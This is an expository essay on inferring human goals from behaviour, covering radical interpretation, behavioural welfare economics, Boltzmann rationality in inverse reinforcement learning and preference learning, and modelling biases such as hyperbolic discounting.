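A helper who treats cake at night as a lapse is making what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. "Normative" can mean several things here. It may mean only that the woman's behaviour doesn't establish the assumption. It may mean that nobody can say what she wants or believes without relying on standards of rationality. Or it may mean that the helper makes a value judgement by deciding to serve her wish for salad and correct her habit of taking cake. The third meaning doesn't follow from the first, because an assumption can go beyond the behavioural data without being a value judgement.

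### A gap in the data is not yet a value judgement

Suppose two pocket calculators give the same answer to every multiplication, but one works the answer out and the other looks it up in a stored table. Someone who only presses the keys and reads the display can never tell which is which, though she could find out by opening them. The difference is an ordinary fact about how the calculators work, even though their answers don't reveal it.

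A person's goals could be a fact of this kind, since the impossibility theorem covers only evidence from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison with Hume is therefore misleading, because "she wants coffee" describes a person and can be true even if nobody ought to bring her any. Hume's gap is between "she wants coffee" and "he should bring her coffee", and it would remain even if a helper knew her wants perfectly.

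Their definition of a normative assumption also covers both beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and beliefs about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The belief that few people want to find a café locked is of the first kind, and it is simply true or false.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. But an unlearned assumption need not be a value. For example, people tend to see pits rather than bumps in a photograph of a pitted surface because they assume that the light comes from above, and this assumption would be a belief about light even if it were innate.

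### Radical interpretation

Philosophers discussed the claim about standards of rationality long before anyone tried to program a machine to infer goals. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who starts with only the physical facts about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body and his whole physical history. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The data are far richer than a policy, since they include Karl's brain, but Lewis thinks the interpreter still needs principles that connect physical facts with beliefs and desires.

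Lewis lists six principles, four of which mainly concern language. The other two matter most for inferring goals:

- The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the things he could have done, the one he did should have the highest expected utility, or at least tie for it.
- The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. By this Lewis means roughly what the interpreter would believe and desire in Karl's place.

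The Rationalization Principle rules out the perverse reading of the salad-eater, on which she always picks what she wants least. Charity counts against the idea that the café-goer wanted to find the door locked, because hardly any interpreter can imagine wanting that. It allows her a false belief about the closing time if, say, an old notice would have misled the interpreter too. Lewis makes Charity more exact by requiring that the interpreter and Karl share a method of reasoning, which would lead each from their own evidence to their own beliefs, and basic values, which would lead each from those beliefs to their own desires. Both requirements hold only approximately, because people's upbringing may change how they reason and what they value. Karl, for example, may have learned to like raw eel.

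Lewis takes these principles from everyone's common-sense theory of persons, which he thinks partly defines its own terms. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits the principles. The claim that nearly every human being has such a system is then empirical, though very well confirmed. On this view, an observer who says that the salad-eater wants cake at noon and always acts against her wishes is misusing the word "want".

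Donald Davidson, whose own paper "Radical Interpretation" appeared a year earlier, was mainly interested in language. An interpreter has to know what a speaker believes to tell what her sentence means, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker's beliefs are largely true, as judged by the interpreter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter may revise any particular belief he ascribes to her, but he can't give up this assumption of charity, because all interpretation presupposes it.

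Charity doesn't always determine which interpretation to choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. The planner and the reward function pose the same problem, with goals in place of meaning. Davidson held that the interpreter may choose either reading as long as he sticks to it, just as we can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Converting between the scales loses nothing, but the choice of reading changes what a helper should do. If the speaker asks for a blue stone, the helper should fetch an emerald on one reading and a sapphire on the other.

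Lewis was more confident that the right constraints would settle such questions. If someone proved that two very different accounts of Karl both fitted all the known constraints perfectly, Lewis would conclude, as an avowed matter of faith, that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that charity depends on who is being charitable, since three interpreters with different desires and evidence will interpret the same woman in three ways. They also examine whether decision theory could settle the interpretation, because it contains theorems that derive a person's degrees of belief and desire from her preferences. They argue that a method built on the existing theorems will fail because it either allows several interpretations, does not apply to ordinary people, or needs information that the interpreter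 cannot have.

Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. Scientists predict how planets behave from their physical make-up, while for an alarm clock it is enough to know what its makers designed it to do. For people and good chess computers, it is often most practical to take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means working out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett differs from Lewis in not claiming that the rival interpretations can be narrowed down to one. The stance is least useful when people make mistakes, which is when a helper most needs it. Someone taking the stance expects a person to do what she ought to do, given what she ought to believe and want, and so needs a further account of how she goes wrong.

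Other philosophers deny that interpretation needs charity. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if Davidson were right, the sceptical worry that our beliefs about the world might be mostly false could never arise, which is absurd. McGinn prefers to begin with what the speaker perceives and ascribe beliefs afterwards. That may well work for beliefs about rabbits and rain, but it is less clear how it would work for desires, since two people can see the same cake and want different things.

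There is also no single standard of rationality to assume. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) sorts psychologists' models into four groups. The first counts a belief as rational if it follows logically from what the person knows, the second if it fits the laws of probability, and the third if holding it leads to better outcomes than the alternatives. The fourth contains models based on rules of thumb, many of which set no ideal standard. An interpreter who tests for logic will therefore find mistakes that one who tests for outcomes does not. Some theories also explain apparent biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time.

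Even if Lewis and Davidson are right that ascribing goals always involves a standard of rationality, that doesn't make the ascription a value judgement about what anyone should do. A detective can use a standard of good reasoning to conclude that a burglar wanted the jewels and sensibly chose the window with the broken latch, without wishing to help him reason better. Lewis's version of charity comes closer to a value judgement, because the interpreter has to use his own opinion of what Karl ought to desire. If the evidence leaves it open whether Karl wants money or leisure, an interpreter who cares about money will be inclined to conclude that Karl wants money.

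### If goals are states of the brain

Someone who thinks that goals are real states of the brain can accept the impossibility theorem but deny that it matters much. Suppose a state in the café-goer's brain represents drinking coffee. It makes her search for ways to get coffee, ends the search when she has it and leaves her disappointed when she fails. Another state records, wrongly, that the café closes at six. A neuroscientist who understood the brain well enough could find both states, and would find none that represents a locked door as something to seek. The decomposition in which she wants whatever she does would then be false, just as it is false that the first calculator uses a table. On this view, the missing facts are psychological and don't depend on an observer's values.

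This also explains why people agree so often about one another's goals. They have similar brains, and their shared assumptions are roughly correct.

The view even allows for the perverse person, whom Lewis's principles seem to rule out by definition. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that he had stated his problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. If a brain state counts as wanting cake because of what it usually does in human beings, somebody could have that state and avoid cake because of it, through some fault. She would be very unusual, but a scan could in principle distinguish her from someone who dislikes cake. The negative pair would therefore not fit her brain as well as the original does.

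The usual reply is that someone must still say which brain states count as goals. Cravings, habits, plans, fears and ideals all affect what a person does. In the salad-eater's brain, one process may respond to the sight of cake while another maintains the resolution she made at noon. A complete scan would show both processes and how strongly each affects her, but not whether either is a goal or a fault. Lewis's common-sense theory lets us classify them, but only where something more or less fits it. His own example of a poor fit is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. In that case an interpreter can compromise between the principles in several ways, none better than the others.

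This reply conflates the question of whether a craving counts as a desire with the question of which desires a helper should serve. The first is about how to use a word, like the question of whether Pluto is a planet, which astronomers answered without discovering anything new about Pluto. Someone who believes that goals are brain states can classify both of the salad-eater's processes as desires and report that they conflict, but more neuroscience won't settle which one the helper should serve. He might follow whichever desire she endorses when she thinks it over. What she would endorse is another psychological fact, but his decision to be guided by it is a value judgement. There may not even be a single fact about what she would endorse, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which something as trivial as the order of the questions changed people's assessments of their own values.

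So facts about the brain could rule out the perverse reading and most of the degenerate ones. The value judgement is needed only for people with conflicting motives, though nearly everyone has them.

Some researchers who want machines to learn human values argue that a machine should model people as people model one another, with beliefs and desires as basic building blocks. In their view, predicting people isn't enough, even with a simple model. The best predictor would be a description of every atom in a person's body, but that description contains no wants or mistakes. A model of a perfectly rational consumer includes very clear wants but describes real people poorly. Between these extremes, a model that is flexible enough to capture human judgements about wants is probably also flexible enough to predict behaviour in some quite different way, so training it on predictions alone can't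 guarantee that it will contain anything a person would recognise as a want.

Psychologists can study how people model one another, so this proposal makes a philosophical problem partly empirical. But people don't all model one another in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They add that any decomposition of a person's policy would contain information about whoever made it, including their culture and personality. A designer who wants a machine to judge as people do therefore has to choose whose judgments it should follow.

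### Chocolate, lottery tickets, seatbelts and the Allais choices

Anchoring makes people's offers for chocolate rise with their social security digits, just as they rise with its quality. As far as the behaviour goes, the two effects are alike. An observer could write

$$\text{price offered} = a + b \times \text{quality} + c \times \text{digits}$$

and estimate $b$ and $c$ from the same data. Nothing in the numbers marks $b$ as a taste and $c$ as a bias. Almost everyone draws the line there anyway, because the chocolate's quality changes what it is like to eat and the digits don't.

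Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a test that captures this reason. The test asks which features of a decision would stay the same if a planner chose on the person's behalf. If the choice is between a red car and a green one, the colour is the same whoever chooses, so it belongs to the car. If someone reads out a number to the buyer just before she chooses, the number is a condition of her choice, because it would no longer be present if the planner chose for her. Bernheim and Rangel don't claim that analysts must use this test. They note that one could treat almost any feature of a decision as part of the object, but then each object would be available in only one situation and choices would give a planner very little guidance. They also expect analysts to differ over which features belong to the object.

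It is harder to say whether buying a lottery ticket is a mistake. Suppose that a ticket costs £2 and pays back £1 on average. A buyer who overestimates her chance of winning tenfold has made a factual error, and telling her the odds might stop her. Another buyer knows the odds and pays for a week of imagining what she would do with the money. Her purchase is no more a mistake than buying a cinema ticket. The two can behave identically at the counter, but asking them about the odds would tell them apart. It would not settle whether a third buyer is making a mistake if she can recite the odds but still feels each Saturday that this week is different.

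An observer who assumes perfect rationality must conclude that a driver who never wears a seatbelt cares more about driving without one than about avoiding the added risk of death. Most people would call her careless. They reason that she doesn't want to die, that wearing the belt hardly bothers her and that she probably doesn't think about accidents when she starts the car. Each of these is a claim about her psychology and could be false. If she did think about accidents every morning, and found the belt so unpleasant that she accepted the risk, calling her choice a mistake would mean overruling her own preferences.

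The Allais choices, named after the economist Maurice Allais, are the hardest of the four, because experts disagree about them even when they agree on the facts. In the first choice, a person chooses between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, the options are an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of £5 million in the second.

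Let $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the values she puts on £1 million and £5 million, and let nothing be worth 0. If she maximises expected value in this sense, her first choice implies

$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5.$$

Her second choice implies $0.10\,u_5 > 0.11\,u_1$. No values of $u_1$ and $u_5$ satisfy both inequalities, so she seems to have made a mistake somewhere.

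But suppose she would feel terrible if she gave up a certain million and won nothing, and that this regret counts as part of the outcome. Let $u_1 = 1$ and $u_5 = 1.2$, and let winning nothing in the first choice be worth −2. The first gamble is then worth $0.12 + 0.89 - 0.02 = 0.99$, which is less than the 1 that the certain million is worth. In the second choice there is no certain prize to give up, so winning nothing is still worth 0, and she compares 0.12 with 0.11. Both of her choices are now the best available. Whether she made a mistake depends on whether regret is a consequence she may reasonably want to avoid or a feeling she should learn to ignore.

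In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to such choices and thereby changed some people's minds about which answer was rational. An observer who wants to use the person's own standard of rationality therefore has to decide whether to ask her before or after she hears the argument, and who should be allowed to argue with her.

### How economists decide which choices to respect

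Economists have to give advice on taxes and pensions even while philosophers disagree, and revealed preference doesn't help them when a person's choices conflict. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2009) describes several alternatives. Some economists assume that people have well-defined objectives behind their imperfect choices and try to infer those objectives. Others want to measure well-being directly. Bernheim thinks both approaches have serious conceptual difficulties and prefers the one he developed with Rangel, which defines welfare in terms of choice without asking what lies behind it.

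An invented example shows how three answers differ. Ruth eats in a canteen that offers fruit, cake and jelly. She never takes the jelly if either of the others is available. Whether she takes fruit or cake depends on how the manager sets out the counter and on the sign next to the cake. The cake always contains sugar.

| On the counter | Sign on the cake | Ruth takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in front | "Contains sugar" | Fruit |
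| Cake in front | "Contains sugar" | Cake |
| Fruit in front | "Sugar-free" | Cake |

Bernheim and Rangel count $x$ as better than $y$ only if Ruth never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Fruit and cake therefore both count as better than jelly. Neither fruit nor cake counts as better than the other, because she sometimes chooses each when the other is available.

This relation can leave many comparisons undecided, but it never forms a cycle. Suppose fruit were better than cake, cake better than jelly, and jelly better than fruit. If Ruth were offered all three, she couldn't take the cake because fruit is available, the jelly because cake is available, or the fruit because jelly is available. She would have to take nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she chooses something from every set. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any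 relation that makes more distinctions will sometimes imply that a person should have chosen something else.

Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude suspect choices before ranking the options, such as choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person. Choices made under the false sign are obvious candidates. Excluding them doesn't help to rank fruit and cake, because Ruth's choices still change with the layout. Fruit ranks higher if the analyst also excludes the days when the cake is in front, and cake ranks higher if he instead excludes the days when the fruit is in front. He can't tell from the relation itself which layout is suspect. Bernheim and Rangel want such exclusions to be explicit and, where possible, based on objective criteria.

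When applied to anchoring, the method gives a range of values for an item. Suppose a man will pay up to £1 for a chocolate bar after hearing a low number and up to £3 after hearing a high one. Buying the bar is better for him if it costs less than £1, and keeping his money is better if it costs more than £3. At prices in between, the method doesn't determine which is better. The range narrows as the number's effect weakens, and if the effect disappears, the method agrees with standard economics.

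The salad-eater's choices also don't settle what counts as a mistake if at noon she would choose salad for dinner but in the evening she takes cake. Bernheim and Rangel discuss cases like this, in which someone prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people trust the advance choice because it is free of temptation, while others trust the later one because the person properly appreciates the options only then. Bernheim and Rangel say that choice patterns cannot resolve this dispute, and by default they count both choices.

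They justify relying on choices by saying that choices provide guidance "because they are choices", whether or not they reveal the person's goals. This is an explicit value judgement, and it means they don't have to find a planner. But they have little to offer someone who thinks that people regularly defeat their own purposes even when their choices are unforced and well informed.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin instead try to identify mistakes. They agree that an economist cannot infer preferences from choices alone, so they add assumptions, above all that many mistakes come from false beliefs. The economist can check beliefs against the facts. To find out what Ruth believes on the day of the false sign, he lets her choose between a pound if the cake contains sugar and a pound if it doesn't. If she bets that it doesn't, her belief is false, and he has a reason to set aside her choice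 of cake that day. She takes fruit when the layout is the same and the sign is true, so fruit is his best estimate of what she wanted.

The bet reveals her belief only if she would value the pound equally whether or not there is sugar in the cake. This is an assumption about her preferences, though hardly anybody would dispute it. A more serious limit is that the method can show that the sign misled her, but not whether the layout did. On days when the sign is true, Ruth knows exactly what is in the cake, wherever it stands, so she has no false belief about either dessert that could explain why she takes fruit on one day and cake on another.

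Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) think that many behavioural economists misunderstand this remaining case. Those economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, whose consistent preferences would remain if the shell's errors were removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no psychological evidence for such an agent. Ruth may take whatever looks appetising, which may depend on what is near. She hasn't reasoned badly, so correcting her reasoning would not give her a fixed ranking of fruit and cake. On their view, there may be no answer to what she really prefers, in which case any answer an economist gives is made up.

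Their criticism applies to an analyst who excludes one of the two layouts on the grounds that it distorts what Ruth truly wants. It does not affect the verdict on the false sign, since one can think that Ruth was misinformed about sugar without believing in an inner agent. It also does not directly affect Bernheim and Rangel's refusal to rank fruit and cake, which involves no claim about hidden preferences. But it does raise a difficulty for the view that goals are brain states, because a scan of Ruth's brain might find a process that makes nearby food attractive and nothing that ranks fruit against cake in general.

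The canteen manager still has to put something at the front of the counter. She can choose with Ruth's health in mind, try to sell the cake before it goes stale, or toss a coin. She can't justify either layout as what Ruth wanted all along unless she learns more about Ruth than Ruth's choices here reveal. Some writers think helpers in her position should follow the standards of their role instead of preferences.

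## Treating people as noisily rational

Most researchers who infer goals from behaviour don't decide case by case which choices were mistakes. They assume that anybody can pick the wrong option at any time, and that people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual model of this is Boltzmann rationality. If option $a$ is worth $v(a)$ to a person, she chooses it with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta v(b)}},$$

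where the sum runs over all her options. In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action includes what she can expect to gain from it later. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. If one of two options is better by one unit, she picks it 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 3.

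This model handles occasional mistakes better than perfect rationality does. Suppose a woman buys coffee on nine days and tea on the tenth, with nothing else changed. An observer who assumes she always picks the best option has to conclude she is indifferent, because otherwise she would never have bought the tea. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 concludes that coffee is worth about 2.2 units more to her than tea.

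### Three origins of the formula

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is on offer. If someone picks coffee twice as often as tea, she still does so when the café adds juice to the menu. Suppose also that the ratio depends only on the gap in value, and write $\psi(d)$ for the ratio when the gap is $d$. If coffee is worth $d_1$ more than tea, and tea is worth $d_2$ more than juice, then multiplying the two ratios gives the ratio of coffee to juice:

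$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2).$$

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d) = e^{\beta d}$, which gives the Boltzmann formula. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) presents this argument and notes that it requires at least three options. With two options, any increasing function of the gap satisfies the axiom, so the axiom does not single out the Boltzmann formula for pairwise choices, including those people make when they compare AI systems' answers to rate them.

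Econometricians reached the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. They give each option a value that the observer can model plus a shock that only the person knows about, such as a friend being on the bus today. The person always chooses the option with the highest total. Rawat and Rust show that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, the observer sees exactly the Boltzmann frequencies, with β equal to one divided by the scale of the shocks. Here the person is fully rational, and the noise comes from what the observer doesn't know. Economists use the Gumbel distribution largely because it leads to a simple formula, which the normal distribution does not.

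The third origin is *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). The observer describes each route a person could take by features such as its length and number of turns, and works out the average features of the routes the person took. Many probability distributions over routes have those averages. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. A route's probability is then proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, and the observer takes this sum as the reward. β does not appear separately because the weights absorb it. The noise here comes from the observer's decision to assume nothing beyond the averages.

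The original method makes wrong predictions when outcomes depend on luck. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the probability of a sequence of events as proportional to $q\,e^{R}$, where $R$ is its total reward and $q$ is the probability of the chance events in it. Suppose a person chooses between a certain reward of 2 and a fair coin toss for 4 or nothing, which are equally good on average. The certain reward gets a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the toss gets $\tfrac12 e^4 + \tfrac12 \approx 27.8$. The formula therefore predicts that she will toss the coin 79 per cent of the time and win 98 per cent of her tosses. A later version, maximum causal entropy, keeps chance events at their real probabilities and applies the exponential weighting only to the person's own actions.

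### Is the worse choice a mistake?

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats Boltzmann noise as an inability to optimise, which is the opposite of the econometric reading. The two readings can give a helper opposite advice. Suppose β = 1 and a person's two options are worth 1 and 0, so that she takes the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the other 27 per cent are mistakes, she gets 0.73 on average, and a helper who always hands her the better option raises this to 1. If she is responding to shocks that average zero, she gets

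$$\ln(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31,$$

because she takes the lower-valued option only on days when it suits her better. The same helper then lowers her average from 1.31 to 1. Her choices are identical in the two cases, as are β and the values in the formula, so fitting the model more accurately won't tell the helper whether to step in.

The gap of 0.58 between 1.31 and 0.73 is the entropy of her choices. Pitis interprets it as the value of being able to choose for oneself. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, but they mention a derivation by Matějka and McKay in which entropy measures the effort of finding out about the options. On that account, she sometimes takes the worse option because checking more carefully would have taken more effort than it was worth.

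### The second bus

Luce's axiom fails when some options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. According to the axiom, she still drives as often as she takes the red bus, and she takes the two buses equally often, so each option gets a third of her trips. The predicted share of bus trips therefore rises from one half to two thirds. Pitis gives a similar example with a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined 91 per cent of the probability.

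An observer who infers values from choices makes the corresponding error. If the commuter sensibly goes on driving half the time and splits the rest evenly between the two buses, she drives twice as often as she takes either bus. With β = 1, the observer concludes that driving is worth 0.7 units more to her than the bus. With nine identical buses, he would infer a difference of 2.2 units.

This is a serious problem in robotics, because a person walking round a table can follow countless paths that differ by a centimetre. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, reduce the weight of each path according to how many others resemble it:

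$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}.$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the reward of path $\xi$, and $s(\xi,\xi')$ measures how similar the features of two paths are. If identical options have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, the sum is 2 for each bus and 1 for the car. The probability of choosing the car stays at one half, and the probability of choosing each bus is one quarter.

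To test this, they showed people recruited online a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a path to the left and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group had two extra paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group will go left, while the corrected model still predicts 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which is closer to the corrected model's prediction and significantly different from the Boltzmann model's, but the second group had only 37 people, too few to show that the correction is exactly right.

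The benefit for inferring goals is less certain. In simulations, each model recovered goals better from behaviour that followed that model, so the correction helps only if people choose as it assumes. Bobu and colleagues also had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. For two of three tasks, changing the sample of alternative paths affected inferences from a single demonstration less with the correction than without it. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the ordinary Boltzmann model gave more consistent results.

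Economists have an older remedy, the nested logit model, in which the commuter first chooses between car and bus and then between buses. Both remedies require the analyst to say which options are alike. The red and blue buses are duplicates only if the commuter doesn't care about colour, so the analyst has to know something about her preferences before inferring the rest.

### What choices reveal about β

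Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,\bigl(v(a) - v(b)\bigr).$$

An observer who watches someone choose between $a$ and $b$ learns only the product of β and the gap in value between the options, however many choices he sees. A person who picks $a$ 73 per cent of the time may have β = 1 and a gap of one unit, or β = 10 and a gap of a tenth of a unit. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that we therefore cannot tell a highly rational agent playing for low stakes from a highly irrational one playing for high stakes.

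The product is also the same if β and the gap are both −1. This is the perverse person again, whom researchers exclude with the normative assumption that β is positive.

If β is positive and the same for all her choices, its size doesn't affect which option the observer thinks she prefers, but it matters when he compares people. Suppose Ann takes coffee over tea 95 per cent of the time and Ben 73 per cent, and only one cup of coffee is left. Ann may care more about coffee, or she may just be more consistent. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) uses β to measure an individual's consistency, which requires fixing the scale of values first. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes it by requiring each person's reward weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. If the options differ in enough ways, the choices then determine both the weights and the noise. But this scale is a choice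 of units, so it wouldn't show whether Ann or Ben would enjoy the last cup more.

Payments can give the observer a known difference in value between options. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates a separate β for each person from choices that involve known payments. For example, if someone takes £2 over £1 in 95 per cent of trials, her β is about 3 per pound. To apply that figure to other choices, the observer must assume that she is no more careful with cash than with those choices.

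### Fitting β to different kinds of feedback

β also matters when an observer combines several kinds of evidence, because people do some things more reliably than others. Many researchers set β to 1 for everything, or leave it out of the formula, which has the same effect. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it is worth estimating β separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and decisions about when to stop a moving robot.

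The researchers give each person a known reward function to pursue, then find the β that makes the person's responses most probable. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, the program used five responses for each of four known reward functions to fit β, then five more to infer an unknown reward function. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as possible and 1 means doing no better than moving at random. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, fitting β led to much lower regret than using the default, and did about as well as knowing the true β.

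Fitting β sometimes helped even when the simulated people had systematic biases, which recur in the same direction and so don't average out. For people who were both short-sighted and too attentive to the most intense moments, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β didn't help for people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. When people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model could match their behaviour almost perfectly, but it did so about equally well with every reward function, so the good fit didn't help identify what they wanted.

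Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. A noisy person can go wrong in many ways when demonstrating a path but in only one way when comparing two, so comparisons are more informative when β is low. The study was small, and its participants were pursuing goals they had just been given. People may be more or less reliable when pursuing their own goals.

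Recent work still often leaves β to the designer. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require someone to specify β in advance, and lists estimating it along with the rewards as future work. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature its own β in each question. Setting a feature's β to zero assumes that the person ignored that feature when she answered, which a single β for the person can't represent. But the robot sets these values before it asks, so it is assuming what she will notice, not inferring it from her answers.

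### When the same mistake recurs

Suppose a person really prefers $a$ to $b$ by one unit but chooses $b$ ten times running. The observer assumes β = 1 and considers two possibilities, that $a$ is better by one unit and that $b$ is. Each choice of $b$ has a probability of 0.73 if $b$ is better and 0.27 if $a$ is, and the ratio of these is $e$. After ten choices the odds have moved by

$$e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

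to 1 towards the reversed goal. Ten more of the same mistake would take them to nearly 500 million to 1. Collecting more data makes the observer more certain of something false.

His mistake is treating the ten choices as ten separate pieces of evidence. If her mistakes were independent of each other, she would make ten in a row only about twice in a million attempts, so he is right to look for another explanation. But a single cause, such as a false belief or a habit, can produce all ten. The econometric version has the same weakness. Rawat and Rust call the assumption that shocks are independent over time restrictive and say economists make it to keep the computation manageable.

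This model assumes that in every situation people choose the best option more often than any other. If someone picks the worse of two options less than half the time, the observer underestimates how much she prefers the better one but still identifies which one she prefers. If she picks the worse one more than half the time, he concludes that she prefers it. So when the salad-eater takes cake every night, he concludes that she wants cake at night. If he instead assumes that her tastes are the same at noon and at night, ten salads at noon and ten cakes at night cancel out, and the best fit is that she chooses at random or doesn't care, although her behaviour is perfectly regular.

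Steinhardt and Evans found both errors in one simulation. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. An observer assumes that she is rational apart from Boltzmann noise, and estimates the amount of noise as he watches. After six days, he is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, he decides that her choices were extremely noisy all along, and his estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it started.

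Assuming a lower β slows the shift toward the wrong goal. At β = 0.1 it takes a hundred repetitions of the mistake to reach odds of 22,000 to 1, whereas at β = 3 ten repetitions move the odds by about ten trillion to 1. This is why Ghosal and colleagues advise researchers who can't estimate β accurately to guess low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* supports this advice when data is limited. With small amounts of data, its method worked best when the demonstrator's rationality was deliberately underestimated. But a low β doesn't change the direction of the inference, so enough repetitions still lead to the wrong goal.

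To change the direction, the observer has to trust some choices less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each choice. They simulated raters answering questions on which people tend to make known errors of reasoning, and had the raters prefer the biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. A language model estimated how likely each preference was to reflect a bias. The higher the estimate, the closer to zero they set β for that preference, so that it counted for less. They then used the preferences to train another language model, which answered 67.6 per cent of new questions correctly, up from 42.4 per cent before training. With every fixed β they tried, the figure was about 1.7 per cent. Changing a fixed β strengthens or weakens all the preferences together, so the model still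 learns the biased answers that most of them favour.

The method's success depended on how well the first language model recognised each bias. Where the model was right more than 85 per cent of the time, the method beat a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. Where the model did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues could measure this because their questions had correct answers or an agreed measure of bias. There is no agreed way to check whether eating cake at night is a lapse. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

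## Writing known biases and limits into the model

An observer who recognises a bias in a choice can give that choice less weight, as Horter and colleagues did, but he then learns less from it. He can instead write the bias into the planner. If he knows how people put off unpleasant tasks, he can learn something from a delay about how much a person wants the task done.

To do this, he gives the planner a setting for each bias, such as how steeply the person discounts the future, and estimates these settings together with the reward function. If $k$ stands for the settings, he computes

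$$P(R, k \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\,P(k)\prod_{i} P(a_i \mid s_i, R, k)$$

and then adds up the probabilities over all values of $k$ to see which goals are likely. He still has to decide which biases to include, and any bias he leaves out will look like a preference or like noise.

### Putting off a task

Suppose someone has to write a report. The work costs her 1 on the day she does it and pays 3.3 two days later. She divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$, a pattern that psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. On any given day, her options look like this:

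$$\text{work today: } -1 + \frac{3.3}{3} = 0.10$$
$$\text{work tomorrow: } -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3.3}{4} = 0.325$$

Waiting looks better, so she waits. The next day the figures are the same, so she waits again. On the last day before the deadline she chooses between 0.10 and nothing, so she works. If the reward were 2.9, working today would be worth −0.03 and working tomorrow 0.225. She would then keep planning to work the next day and never do it, although the reward is nearly three times the cost.

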